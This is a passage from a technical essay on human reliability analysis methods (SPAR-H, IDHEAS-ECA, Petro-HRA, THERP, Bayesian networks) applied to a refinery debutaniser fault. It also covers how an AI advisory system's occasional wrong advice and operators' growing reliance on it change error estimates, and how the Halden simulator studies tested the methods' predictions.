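To find Pc, the analyst estimates an error probability for each step of the task. The base probability depends on how familiar the situation is, how reliable the information is and how complex the task is. If none of these is a problem, the base is 0.0001 for detection or action and 0.001 for diagnosis or decision. The manual gives a base of 0.1 for diagnosing a fault from conflicting cues, which is the main difficulty with the debutaniser.

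The other 17 factors have weights, which analysts add together where SPAR-H would multiply them. With weights w₁, w₂ and so on, the probability for one step is

base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]

Time pressure has a weight of 2 for detection and diagnosis, 1.15 for decision and 3 for action:

| Step | Base | Weight for time pressure | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.0001 | 2 | 0.0002 |
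| Diagnosis | 0.1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Decision | 0.001 | 1.15 | 0.00115 |
| Action | 0.0001 | 3 | 0.0003 |

The operator has to succeed at all four steps, so the analyst multiplies the four chances of success and subtracts the result from one. This gives a Pc of about 0.20, nearly all of it from diagnosis. Time pressure is counted in Pc because hurrying causes errors even when the operator finishes in time.

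For Pt, the analyst needs to know how much the required time varies. The NRC's manual explains how to turn a range into a probability distribution. Suppose experienced operators are 80% confident that the whole job would take between 5 and 13 minutes. If the times follow a normal distribution, the mean is 9 minutes and the standard deviation is 8/(2 × 1.28), or 3.1 minutes. The 15-minute limit is then 1.92 standard deviations above the mean, and the chance of exceeding it is 0.027. The overall HEP is

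1 − (1 − 0.20)(1 − 0.027) ≈ 0.22

The time available is uncertain too, because nobody knows exactly how fast the column is filling. If the time available has a standard deviation of two minutes, Pt rises to about 0.05.

Splitting the estimate this way helps to separate the effects of automation. An operator who is out of the loop may reach the right diagnosis but take longer because they first have to find out what APC has been doing. If this adds three minutes to the average time, Pt rises from 0.027 to 0.17 and the HEP from 0.22 to 0.34, even though the operator is no more likely to misunderstand the fault. Better displays or an earlier alarm could recover those minutes.

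IDHEAS-ECA also accounts most clearly for skill fade, because one of its weights depends on how recently the operator was trained. For diagnosis, decision and action, the weight is 1 if training is at least every six months, 1.2 if the gap is 6 to 12 months, and 10 if it is more than four years. The table gives no value for gaps between one and four years, the range in which many start-ups and major upsets fall.

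If the debutaniser's operator last trained nine months ago, the diagnosis probability rises only from 0.20 to 0.22. After more than four years it is 0.1 × (1 + 1 + 9), or 1.1, which counts as certain failure. The weight of 1 for the first six months is hard to reconcile with how much the waste-water students forgot in two weeks, though it may suit well-trained crews with procedures.

Some of the weights are based on very little evidence. NRC staff derived the weights from a database of experiments and plant records, and filled the gaps with interpolation and judgement. They used 1.1 as a placeholder where studies indicated some harm but gave no usable numbers, and 1.2 where performance data existed but could not be converted into error rates. Many of the weights for poor staffing are 1.1, so an analyst should not take them to mean that a missing operator raises the probability of error by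 only 10%.

The choice of base probability is open to the same dispute as in SPAR-H, with smaller consequences. If the analyst treated the transmitter as misleading key information, with a base of 0.3, instead of treating the readings as conflicting cues, with a base of 0.1, the chance of a wrong diagnosis would triple to 0.6.

### What Petro-HRA changes

All but one of these methods came from the nuclear industry, where crews are larger and procedures more detailed than at most refineries. Petro-HRA is an adaptation of SPAR-H for oil and gas plants. Norwegian researchers published it in 2017 after a project funded by the Research Council of Norway. The Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), which also runs the Halden research, says in *The Petro-HRA Project* that several petroleum projects in Norway have used the method since.

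Petro-HRA gives analysts much more help than SPAR-H with the work before the calculation. The NRC built SPAR-H for use with existing models of nuclear plants, which already specified the human failures to analyse. An oil company often has no such model, so its analysts have to find out which operator actions matter, interview the people who do them and describe the task before they can rate anything. For the debutaniser, an analyst would find out at this stage whether the flows appear on the same screen as the level.

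The base probability is 0.01 for every task, with no separate value for actions. This makes little difference in the debutaniser example, because slips in closing the valve contributed only 0.002 to the SPAR-H estimate. It would matter more for a long sequence of simple actions.

Petro-HRA uses nine factors instead of SPAR-H's eight. It drops fitness for duty and splits work processes into two factors, "teamwork" and "attitudes to safety, work and management support". It adds the physical working environment, which matters to someone opening a valve on an offshore platform in winter. It also replaces general stress with threat stress, the fear of harm to oneself. A debutaniser operator in a control room far from the column might feel rushed but not threatened, so an analyst could rate stress lower than in SPAR-H.

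The researchers also changed the levels and multipliers. While developing the method, some of them argued that SPAR-H's categories for displays did not suit computerised control rooms. They wanted more levels, including one for displays so bad that nobody could reasonably expect the operator to succeed. Finer levels would help with the drifting transmitter, where SPAR-H's multiplier jumps from 10 to 50.

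The method covers only what operators do after an event has started, such as responding to the temperature alarm. It does not estimate the chance that a technician calibrates the transmitter badly or that an operator fails to notice the drift. In 2020 the oil company Equinor funded an update, for which IFE and the consultancy DNV reviewed ten earlier analyses and interviewed users. The revised guideline has two parts and clearer examples.

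### Comparing the estimates

The estimates for a trained debutaniser operator cover a wide range:

| Method and judgement | HEP |
|---|---|
| HEART, following a procedure | 0.008 |
| SPAR-H, transmitter not counted as misleading | 0.04 |
| THERP's diagnosis curve, without adjustments | 0.06 |
| IDHEAS-ECA, conflicting cues | 0.22 |
| HEART, complex task | 0.40 |
| SPAR-H, transmitter counted as misleading | 0.67 |

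The highest figure is almost 90 times the lowest. The choice of method explains only part of this gap, since HEART and SPAR-H each produce both a low and a high figure. Much of the disagreement is about whether the operator can easily see that the level reading is wrong, which the formulas can't determine. A trainer could learn more about this by testing a few operators on a simulator with a drifting transmitter than by debating the multipliers.

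Whaley and colleagues expect HEPs for this kind of task, a response after an event has begun, to fall between 0.0001 and 0.1. The 0.04 is within that range and its assumptions are easy to trace, so it is a reasonable starting estimate for a trained operator who has no advisory system and can see the flows. It is too optimistic for a plant where those conditions don't hold.

### When a second person checks

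The shift supervisor might notice that the debutaniser operator has made a mistake. If each has a 0.04 probability of failing, the probability that both fail is 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016, but only if the supervisor's chance of failing is the same whether or not the operator has failed.

The supervisor's chance of error usually depends on whether the operator has already failed. The supervisor sees the same normal level on the same screen, and may first hear about the problem from an operator who is sure that the column needs steam. This link between failures is called dependence. The probability that both people fail is the operator's human error probability (HEP) multiplied by the supervisor's HEP given that the operator has failed.

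THERP has five levels of dependence, with a formula for each. If b is the supervisor's HEP when working independently, the results for the debutaniser are:

| Dependence | Supervisor's HEP after the operator has failed | With b = 0.04 | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | b | 0.04 | 0.0016 |
| Low | (1 + 19b)/20 | 0.088 | 0.0035 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6b)/7 | 0.18 | 0.0071 |
| High | (1 + b)/2 | 0.52 | 0.021 |
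| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.04 |

Each formula is a weighted average of b and certain failure. Low dependence, for example, means that the supervisor repeats the operator's mistake in one case out of 20 and judges independently in the other 19. The supervisor's HEP after the operator has failed therefore cannot fall below 1/20 at low dependence, 1/7 at moderate or 1/2 at high, however good the supervisor is.

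SPAR-H analysts use the same five levels. They choose one based on whether the same crew is involved, how close together the tasks are in time, whether they happen in the same place, and whether any new cues appear. Whaley and colleagues add that dependence between two larger tasks comes from a shared mistaken belief about the plant. Analysts should therefore identify the belief that connects two failures, rather than assume dependence because one follows the other. In the debutaniser case, the belief is easy to identify because both people may believe the level reading.

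SPAR-H also has a rule for successive checkers of the same work. A second checker must be assigned at least moderate dependence, and a third or fourth at least high, unless the analyst can justify less. Whaley and colleagues restrict this rule to people literally looking over the operator's shoulder. Suppose an engineer joins the supervisor at the console, and the operator, supervisor and engineer would each fail 0.04 of the time alone. If their errors were independent, the probability that all three fail would be 0.000064. With low dependence for the supervisor and moderate for the engineer, it is 0.0006, about ten times higher.

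Very small results are suspect even when the failures have no obvious link. Whaley and colleagues suggest a minimum of 0.00001 for a single HEP. They note that men in their forties die of heart attacks at a rate of about one in a million per hour, so below that level an analyst would have to include causes of failure that nobody normally considers.

The dependence formulas also suggest that, when dependence is high, a plant gains more by reducing it than by making the supervisor more reliable. At high dependence, a supervisor who is ten times as reliable reduces the chance that both people fail only from 0.021 to 0.020. Suppose the plant instead keeps the same supervisor but sends someone outside to read a separate gauge on the column and radio the result to the supervisor before the operator offers an explanation. If that reduces the dependence from high to low, the chance that both fail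 drops to 0.0035. The gauge reading would have to arrive within the 15 minutes.

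## Adding automation and AI advice to the error estimate

The estimate of 0.04 for the debutaniser applies to a trained operator who has no advisory system. The company could install one that responds to the temperature alarm by displaying a likely cause and an action. The system should advise the operator to distrust the level reading and cut the feed. If it wrongly advises adding steam, following that advice would worsen the flooding.

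The standard methods have no obvious place for such a system. They estimate the operator's error separately from the machine's, although bad advice makes the operator more likely to fail. They also produce one fixed estimate, while operators may come to rely more on an adviser that performs well and lose skill as they go without practice. IDHEAS-ECA raises its estimate after long gaps in training, but only in coarse steps.

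### An event tree for right and wrong advice

An event tree splits a sequence of events into branches and multiplies the probabilities along each one. If q is the probability that the advice is wrong, then

HEP = (1 − q) · p(fail | right advice) + q · p(fail | wrong advice)

The vertical bar means "given". Nobody appears to have measured these probabilities in a refinery, so the values here are invented:

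| Advice | Probability | Operator fails | Contribution to HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.019 |
| Wrong | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.044 |

The adviser is right 19 times in 20, and when it is right, it halves the operator's chance of failing. Yet the total is slightly higher than the unaided 0.04. An analyst who treated the operator as independent of the adviser would put 0.04 in the second row instead of 0.5. The total would then be 0.021, and the adviser would seem to cut errors by about half.

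The adviser breaks even when the HEP with it equals the unaided HEP, p₀. Writing p(right) and p(wrong) for the two failure probabilities, this happens at

q = (p₀ − p(right)) / (p(wrong) − p(right)) = 0.02/0.48 ≈ 0.042

On these figures the adviser helps only if it is wrong less than about once in 24 alarms.

The 0.5 combines two kinds of operator. One who follows the wrong advice is certain to fail, and one who rejects it still has to diagnose the fault alone, with a 0.04 chance of failing. A value of 0.5 means that about 48% follow it. In the AutoCAMS experiments, between a fifth and three-quarters of students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis followed the first one. That range is wide enough to change the conclusion:

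| Operators who follow wrong advice | Fail when advice is wrong | HEP at q = 0.05 | Break-even q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.23 | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| 48% | 0.50 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| 75% | 0.76 | 0.057 | 0.027 |

These results slightly flatter the adviser, because an operator who considers wrong advice and rejects it has used up some of the 15 minutes.

The break-even point also depends on how well the crew performs without help. Suppose right advice always halves the unaided HEP, and half of operators fail when the advice is wrong. If a good alarm procedure has already cut the unaided HEP to 0.008, an adviser that is wrong more than about once in 120 alarms will raise it. If the unaided HEP is 0.22, the adviser can be wrong more than a quarter of the time and still help. Advice is therefore less useful and riskier for faults that operators already handle well.

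The tree needs a third branch if the adviser sometimes gives no advice. Suppose it gives right advice in 90% of alarms, wrong advice in 5% and none in 5%, and that operators who are used to waiting for advice fail one time in ten when none appears. The total error probability then rises to 0.048.

### When the same instrument misleads both

An operator and an AI adviser may fail together even if the operator never reads the advice, because both depend on the same instruments. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) presents a formal model of people working with AI. It assumes that the person's errors and the AI's are independent given the true state of affairs, and notes that this may not hold in many real deployments. In a process plant, the assumption is likely to fail whenever an instrument is faulty.

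Suppose that in one debutaniser event in ten, a flow reading is missing as well. Both the adviser and the operator then lose their best clue. These figures are invented too, but they keep the averages at 0.05 and 0.04:

| | Flow readings good (90% of events) | Flow reading missing (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser is wrong | 0.01 | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Operator fails alone | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

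When the adviser is wrong, there is an 82% chance that a flow reading is missing. An operator working alone would therefore fail in 26% of these cases, whereas the assumption of independence gives 4%. The assumption makes the error in that branch more than six times too low, even for an operator who ignores the advice completely. Any persuasive effect of the advice would increase the error further.

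The same reasoning applies to q. A supplier's accuracy figure probably averages over many kinds of alarm, but the analyst needs the adviser's accuracy for a drifting transmitter. If an adviser is right 95% of the time overall but gets this fault wrong half the time, the HEP is 0.26.

In *Needs for change of human reliability analysis for new advanced reactors*, Arigi and Bye (2024) suggest that the biggest challenge of more automation may be wrong input that its designers did not expect. They want new methods for analysing errors that people make before an event starts, such as a technician's mistake in calibrating a transmitter. On the debutaniser, one such mistake could mislead the level controller, the adviser and the operator at once. According to the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority's report on small reactors, hidden errors of this kind will probably matter more. Operators who no longer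 actively run the plant make fewer mistakes, but they also have fewer chances to make up for other people's. Both sources concern reactors with very little operating history, so they offer arguments rather than error rates.

Arigi and Bye also note that some new reactors may have a single operator, which would change how analysts account for checking by colleagues. If a refinery replaced the debutaniser's shift supervisor with an AI adviser, it would lose a person who could go outside and read the gauge.

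### Fitting an adviser into the standard methods

Analysts can add an adviser to several existing methods, but the methods differ in whether they can link its errors to the operator's:

| Method | How the adviser enters | Link between its error and the operator's |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | Existing or extra multipliers | Only if the analyst rates right and wrong advice separately |
| IDHEAS-ECA | New ways to fail, some of them under teamwork | Partly |
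| ATHEANA | A search for situations in which wrong advice looks right | Yes, but mostly in words |
| Phoenix | Shared causes in a network of probabilities | Yes, given the conditional probabilities |
| IDAC | The machine as a member of the crew | In principle |

Skogstad and colleagues suggest that analysts could rate an AI system under the existing factors for displays, complexity or training, or under teamwork in Petro-HRA. They warn that the existing values were not set with AI in mind, and would prefer new task types and factors.

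SPAR-H's displays factor gives a usable answer if the analyst applies it to each branch of the tree. Right advice counts as a good display, with a multiplier of 0.5, which lowers the diagnosis part to 0.02 and the total, including action slips, to 0.022. Wrong advice counts as a misleading display, with a multiplier of 50, and gives 0.67. With q at 0.05, the overall HEP is 0.054. An analyst who rated the adviser only once, as a good display because it is usually right, would get 0.022.

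IDHEAS-ECA can handle the two branches in the same way. Suppose correct advice resolves the conflict between the readings and lowers the base probability for diagnosis from 0.1 to 0.001. Wrong advice counts as misleading information, with a base probability of 0.3. Time pressure and the chance of running out of time stay the same.

| Method | No adviser | Right advice | Wrong advice | Overall at q = 0.05 |
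|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPAR-H | 0.042 | 0.022 | 0.67 | 0.054 |
| IDHEAS-ECA | 0.22 | 0.031 | 0.61 | 0.060 |

SPAR-H and IDHEAS-ECA give nearly the same HEP for operators with the adviser, but different HEPs for operators without it. As a result, the adviser raises the HEP by about 30% under SPAR-H and cuts it by almost three-quarters under IDHEAS-ECA. A company deciding whether to install an adviser should therefore first test how well its operators manage alone.

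Michael Hildebrandt of IFE has made more detailed proposals in a series of six reports, and collects them in *Nuclear AI Wiki* (Hildebrandt, 2026). *Report 5* (Nuclear AI Wiki, 2026) lists four new performance shaping factors: the AI's reliability, how well the operator's trust matches that reliability, the quality of communication between the operator and the AI, and whether the AI's recommendation is correct.

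These factors are flawed as SPAR-H multipliers because an operator who trusts the adviser more is less likely to fail when the advice is right and more likely to fail when it is wrong. No single multiplier for trust can therefore be correct. Whether the advice is right also changes from one alarm to the next, unlike lasting conditions such as training or display quality, so it belongs in the event tree as a branch, which Report 5 also recommends. An analyst who used both the branch and the multiplier would count the same error twice.

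Hildebrandt treats the adviser as a member of the team in IDHEAS-ECA and adds four ways to fail. On the debutaniser, the operator might ignore the adviser's message after too many false ones, or wrongly think that the adviser has already cut the feed. The operator might also accept a diagnosis without checking it, or fail to resolve a conflict between the adviser's diagnosis and their own. This is a useful checklist for the interviews and task analysis, but it includes no probabilities. All the numbers in Report 5 are illustrative because, as of April 2026, no data existed from trials of AI in nuclear operations.

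Analysts using ATHEANA (A Technique for Human Event Analysis), another NRC method, look for an error-forcing context, a combination of plant conditions, procedures and human factors that makes an unsafe action seem reasonable. On the debutaniser, cold lower trays, a normal level on the screen and advice to add steam would all support the same wrong diagnosis. The search is valuable because it finds the faults for which both q and the operator's chance of error are high.

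An operator's response can also depend on what they did before the advice appeared. If they have already added steam by mistake, wrong advice will reassure them, while right advice will require them to admit the mistake. The analyst then needs four failure probabilities, one for each combination of right or wrong first action and right or wrong advice. Nuclear AI Wiki's *HRA Methods Compared for AI-Assisted Operations* (2026) finds that ATHEANA can handle this dependence, IDHEAS-ECA can handle it partly, and SPAR-H cannot handle it without changes to its structure. It recommends using ATHEANA to find the dangerous scenarios, IDHEAS-ECA to work out how people fail in them, and SPAR-H to calculate the HEP. The final number would then come from SPAR-H, which handles the dependence worst, so the analyst would have to keep the four cases separate throughout.

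Bye doubts that AI creates failure modes that ordinary automation does not. The person's role is what matters, so a method that starts from the person should still work. The AutoCAMS results support this, since students followed wrong diagnoses from a simple aid. But a list of failure modes does not give their probabilities, and an analysis of the operator alone can't supply q or show when the operator and the adviser will be wrong together. Bye leaves open whether analysts should treat the operator and the adviser as one system, but they have to do so at least for an instrument fault.

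### Bayesian networks and models of crews

A Bayesian network represents causes and effects as linked variables, with a table of probabilities for each link. Phoenix, a more recent HRA method than SPAR-H, uses such networks to connect the conditions in a control room to the ways a crew can fail. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, use it to replace fixed levels of dependence with explicit causes. Two tasks may share a cause, such as the same indicator, or failure in one may change the conditions for the next, for instance by raising stress. For a shared cause with possible states z,

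P(B fails | A fails) = Σ P(B fails | z) · P(z | A fails)

With the adviser's error as A and the operator's as B, this formula gives the 26% in the example of the missing flow reading.

Cheng and colleagues apply the method only to human actions. In their example, a nuclear crew has to open relief valves by hand after a loss of power. If the crew has communicated well while following the procedure, its teamwork and stress levels are probably good, so the chance of operating the wrong valve falls from 0.0004566 to 0.0004468. Even this 2% change is too large, because the paper divides by 1 where Bayes' theorem requires dividing by the probability of good communication, about 0.987. With the correct division, the probability of high stress falls from 0.333 to 0.327, not 0.323.

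A failure would change the estimate far more than a success would. Under the paper's table, observing a miscommunication raises the probability of high stress from 0.333 to 0.79. Likewise, a wrong diagnosis from a reliable adviser is a good reason to suspect the instruments, while another correct one is only weak evidence about their condition.

In *Expanding the Causal Logic Foundations of Human Reliability Analysis*, Levine (2025) built three networks for Phoenix that cover how crews gather information, decide and act. The networks draw on nuclear training simulators, expert knowledge and psychological research. Networks like these could help estimate the operator's errors, but estimating the AI adviser's errors would need separate data.

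IDAC (Information, Decision and Action in Crew context) is a model of how a crew works together. *Human-Autonomy Teams* (Correa-Jullian, Ramos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely, and adds shaping factors for the machine. One is maturity, which covers the variety of data the machine has handled, its test results and the conditions for which it is certified. For the debutaniser, an analyst would ask whether the supplier had ever tested the adviser on a drifting transmitter. Correa-Jullian and colleagues also expect no individual differences between vehicles in a fleet. Copies of one adviser on several columns could likewise all make the same mistake, whereas different operators might not.

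In the process industries, Yang, Demichela and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-based Performance Assessment from Fully Manual to Human-Robot Teaming*, put people and an inspection robot into one event tree, in which the result of one step can change the probabilities of later steps. That structure would suit an AI adviser, but their robot data would not. They start from a rule that the robot must average 50,000 hours between failures, which is a rate of 0.00002 an hour, but the rate they use is a tenth of that. A hardware failure rate also leaves out wrong output from working parts, which is the main concern with an AI adviser.

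Wen (2023), in *The Digital Divide in Process Safety*, studied a gas-liquid separator. He first multiplied the failure probabilities of four safeguards as if they were independent:

0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001

The four safeguards are the control system, the operator's response to an alarm, the safety instrumented system and a manual shutdown. The probability of an accident, estimated with a Bayesian network, was between 0.0000076 and 0.00011, which is 76 to 1,100 times the earlier estimate.

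The gap reflects different inputs as well as dependence between people and machines. The network gives a sensor alone at least a 0.105 chance of failing, whereas the multiplication uses 0.01 for the entire control system. Some of the network's probabilities are also expert judgements. An incident that ends in a successful manual shutdown is less likely in the network's worst case than in its best case, which is hard to explain.

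A fairer test keeps Wen's original inputs and changes only the dependence. If the same operator has to answer the alarm and start the manual shutdown, THERP's formula for high dependence raises the last probability from 0.01 to 0.505. The product becomes about 0.000005, or 50 times the original. Dependence between one operator's two tasks could account for much of the gap between the original product and the network's lower figure. None of this concerns AI advice, because Wen counts ordinary controls, alarms and shutdown systems as AI and leaves learning controllers for later work.

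### Reliance that grows

An estimate made when the adviser is new may not stay valid. Skogstad and colleagues describe a gradual drift in which operators trust the adviser more, react more slowly and become less likely to take control. A system that keeps learning also changes after the analysis, so they suggest that analysts consider dynamic methods, which recalculate the estimate as conditions change.

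Suppose that in the first month the AI adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and 20% of operators would follow wrong advice. Two years later, it is wrong only 3% of the time, but 75% of operators would follow wrong advice. The HEP would rise from 0.031 to 0.042 even though the adviser had become more accurate. These rates are invented, and the AutoCAMS sessions were too short to show whether reliance grows in this way.

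A plant could deal with the drift by giving each estimate an expiry date. It would retest the AI adviser after every software update and occasionally show operators a wrong diagnosis on a simulator to see how many follow it.

### A term for fading skill

Skill fade could enter the estimate as a multiplier that grows with the time since the operator last practised. Boring, Mortenson and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamicizing SPAR-H*, propose a general form for calculating SPAR-H's experience and training factor automatically, which is where such a term would fit. A simple version multiplies the odds of failure by

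M(t) = 1 + 9 · (1 − 2^(−t/h))

Here t is the number of weeks since practice, and h is the half-life, the time in which the operator loses half the skill that will eventually fade. M is 1 right after practice and approaches 10 as t grows. The estimate for the debutaniser therefore rises from 0.04 towards 0.29, the SPAR-H value for a new operator. That limit is probably too high for an experienced operator.

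| Time since practice | Half-life 2 weeks | Half-life 1 year | Half-life 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| 6 months | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| 1 year | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| 3 years | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.14 |

After six months the estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, and existing data can't show which column is right for professionals. A half-life of two weeks roughly fits Henry's debutaniser students, but they were beginners, and their losses did not follow a smooth curve. The waste-water students were tested after gaps of one or two weeks, which can be too short to tell apart curves that diverge later. Both studies measured accuracy or output, and nobody knows how a given loss of accuracy changes the chance of failing to cut the feed within 15 minutes.

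A direct test would need about 120 operators to distinguish a failure rate of 0.06 from one of 0.13 after six months, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Each operator could contribute only one attempt, because the attempt restores some of the skill. Few companies have that many operators for one type of column, so several would have to pool their results.

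In the event tree, fading skill matters mainly when the operator has to diagnose the fault alone. If skill has a half-life of one year and the operator goes a year without practice, the probability that the operator fails after rejecting wrong advice rises from 0.04 to 0.19. The overall HEP rises only from 0.044 to 0.048, because few alarms reach that branch. A company that looked only at the overall HEP could easily miss that when the adviser is out of service, every alarm depends on the unaided operator, who is now almost five times as likely to fail.

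### Which numbers a plant could measure

The easiest input to measure is q, because the test needs no operators. Engineers can run the adviser on simulated faults and count its mistakes. If it correctly diagnosed 71 drifting transmitters in a row, they could be 95% confident that q for this fault was below the break-even value of 0.042. The simulated faults would have to vary as real ones do, with missing flow readings and noisy signals, or the test would underestimate q.

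The operator's side of the estimate is harder. Ramos, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation*, write that the quantitative effect of automation on human performance is still unclear, and propose an experiment on a simulated refinery steam system. The automation works properly for long enough to gain the operator's confidence. Then the water level in a boiler falls, as it would in a leak, and no alarm sounds, although the level display remains correct. The researchers would measure errors of omission by recording how long people take to notice and whether they open the right valve. Replacing the missing alarm with a wrong diagnosis in some sessions would measure how often operators fail when an adviser is wrong, which is the most important probability for estimating the effect of AI advice.

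## How well the estimates match operator data

A company could find out whether the debutaniser's HEP is closer to 0.008 or 0.67 by watching many operators face the drifting transmitter and counting how many fail. Nobody appears to have done this in a chemical plant. Nuclear researchers have come closest, but they have watched few crews.

### Where the numbers come from

Much of the data that Alan Swain collected for THERP came from industries other than nuclear power, as Bye (2018) explains in *Informing HRA by Empirical Data*. In the 1980s, researchers put a lot of work into checking whether the data held for nuclear plants. Developers of later methods reused many of THERP's values and relied on judgement where they had no data. A refinery that uses SPAR-H, one of these later methods, is therefore applying nuclear-industry estimates that rest partly on data from other industries.

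Plant events are the most realistic source of operator data, but plants seldom record when operators coped. Blackett, Eitrheim and Bye (2022), in *The Challenge of Assessing Human Performance and Human Reliability*, note this gap and add that records of rare events are scarce or don't exist.

In a simulator, researchers know exactly how many operators faced a fault and can film what they did. The drawbacks are that operators expect trouble, no one is in real danger, and there are seldom enough runs to measure a small probability.

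### Why rare failures need many trials

If the HEP is p and the runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose 30 operators face the drifting transmitter on a simulator and all of them cut the feed in time. The highest HEP that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence satisfies

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05

This gives p = 0.095, so 30 perfect runs still allow an HEP of almost 0.1. When p is small, the limit is roughly 3/n, and the number of runs needed grows quickly:

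| To show that the HEP is below | Runs needed, all without failure |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 |
| 0.04 | 74 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

Good operators can easily fail such a test. If their true HEP were 0.02, half the limit of 0.04, they would have only a 22% chance of completing 74 runs without a failure. A refinery that tested 20 operators once a year would need almost four years to complete 74 runs, and from the second year the operators would recognise the fault, so several companies would have to pool their results.

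High error probabilities are much easier to measure than low ones. If seven of 14 crews fail a task, the 95% confidence interval for the human error probability (HEP) runs from 0.23 to 0.77, which rules out an estimate of 0.04. Simulator studies can therefore show that an estimate for a hard task is far too low, but they can't confirm a low estimate for an easy task.

### Fourteen crews at Halden

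The largest test of the methods used Halden's full-scope nuclear simulator. Fourteen licensed crews responded to emergencies, and 13 teams of analysts used methods including THERP, HEART, SPAR-H and ATHEANA to predict how likely the crews were to fail. The crews did not know which emergencies they would face, the analysts did not know how the crews had performed, and the researchers who studied the crews had not seen the predictions. The NRC published the overall results in 2014 in *The International HRA Empirical Study*.

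The emergencies involved the steam generators, in which hot water from the reactor flows through thin tubes and boils a separate supply of water. In one emergency, a tube burst and the crew had to isolate the leaking generator. In the other, the generators lost their water supply and the crew had to cool the reactor directly by pumping water in and letting it out through relief valves. Each emergency had a simple version and one with extra faults. The researchers defined 15 failure events across the four scenarios.

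All the crews isolated the right generator in the simple version of the burst-tube scenario. In the harder version, a steam pipe broke at the same time and the radiation readings that normally reveal a burst tube were missing. Seven of the 14 crews failed. According to Bye, most of the successful crews found the leak from other readings, mainly the rising level in one generator, rather than by following the procedure's instructions.

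Later in that scenario, a relief valve stayed partly open, and the crews had five minutes to order the closure of a second valve in the same line. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open succeeded, while all seven whose indicator wrongly showed it as closed failed. This supports SPAR-H's large multiplier for misleading displays, at least where the display is the operator's main clue. The debutaniser's operator also has the flow readings, if they are on the screen.

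The harder version of the lost water supply was even more like the debutaniser. Under the procedure, crews had to start cooling the reactor directly when the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. Two of the gauges stuck slightly above 12% although the generators were empty, so the readings never met the condition. Some crews watched the level trends without realising anything was wrong, because they were absorbed in the procedure for restoring the water supply.

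### How the predictions compared

The teams gave widely varying human error probabilities (HEPs) for the same event, although they all had the same detailed description of it. Several teams gave low HEPs to the events that crews found hardest. Some left out diagnosis, while others described the difficulties correctly but did not raise the HEP to match. Many teams also ranked the events in the wrong order, or gave events of very different difficulty HEPs that differed by less than a factor of ten.

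The NRC found that no method's estimates were consistently too high or too low, so a refinery can't choose a method on the assumption that it will overestimate the chance of error. Methods such as ATHEANA, which look for the ways a crew could go wrong, gave better descriptions of what might happen but not necessarily better HEPs. The underestimates at Halden are a good reason to distrust the debutaniser estimates of 0.008 and 0.04 unless someone has checked that operators can easily see the flows.

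The study also tested how the teams treated dependence, where a first failure makes a second more likely. Some crews failed to start direct cooling before the generators ran dry, but all of them did so before the reactor core was damaged. Most teams had used a model of dependence based on THERP's, and their estimates were too pessimistic. THERP's formula for high dependence predicts that at least half of these crews would fail again. At most ten crews contributed to this result, too few to show how weak the dependence was. But it suggests that analysts should ask what new information reaches a crew after its first mistake, as well as whether the same people are involved. On the debutaniser, for example, a separate alarm for liquid in the overhead pipe might persuade an operator who had ignored the flows.

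The multipliers behind the estimates were harder to test. The Halden researchers could often see on video where a crew went wrong, but they could seldom attribute the failure to one factor. For instance, a crew with better training might have managed despite a poor procedure, so either the training or the procedure could explain the failure.

The Halden failure rates are unsuitable for direct use in a plant's risk analysis. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* explains that the researchers often set stricter criteria for success than a risk analysis would. Several crews that missed a deadline completed the task soon afterwards and brought the emergency under control. For events in which no crew failed, the plausible human error probabilities spanned about three orders of magnitude, and the data ruled out only values above about 0.1.

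### Different analysts, same method

SPAR-H was the only method that two teams used at Halden, so the researchers could not tell how much of the disagreement came from the methods and how much from the analysts. The NRC therefore supported a smaller study in the United States, in which at least two teams used each method.

| | Halden study | US study |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Research simulator | A plant's training simulator |
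| Licensed crews | 14 | 4 |
| Failure events | 15 | 5 |
| Teams of analysts | 13 | 9 |
| How analysts learned about the plant | Documents and written questions | Also a visit, interviews and watching a crew train |

The NRC reported that the US teams still disagreed significantly about every event, though less than the teams at Halden had. Most teams gave higher human error probabilities (HEPs) to harder events. Teams using ASEP, a simplified form of THERP, agreed more closely than those using SPAR-H.

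Two teams sometimes reached similar human error probabilities for different reasons. One might attribute most of the risk to diagnosis, which could lead a plant to buy better displays. Another might attribute most of it to carrying out the action, which could lead a plant to give operators more practice at the controls.

The teams disagreed because they made different judgements of the kind that had led to estimates of both 0.04 and 0.67 for the debutaniser. They divided the task into different steps, estimated different times for them and used different factors to represent the same difficulty. They also disagreed about how likely crews were to catch their own mistakes, and drew different conclusions from interviews with trainers.

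The plant visits may have improved the predictions, but some of the analysts had also taken part in the Halden study, and most knew its results. The US study is better evidence about consistency than about accuracy, because even if all four crews succeed at a task, the result rules out only HEPs above 0.53.

### Current data collection

Between 2006 and 2018, Halden carried out more than 250 simulator runs with about 60 crews. The NRC's SACADA database records how licensed operators perform in simulator training. Because crews train regularly, it can collect many more runs than research projects can. But trainers choose scenarios for their teaching value, so the failure rate in training is not the same as in the plant.

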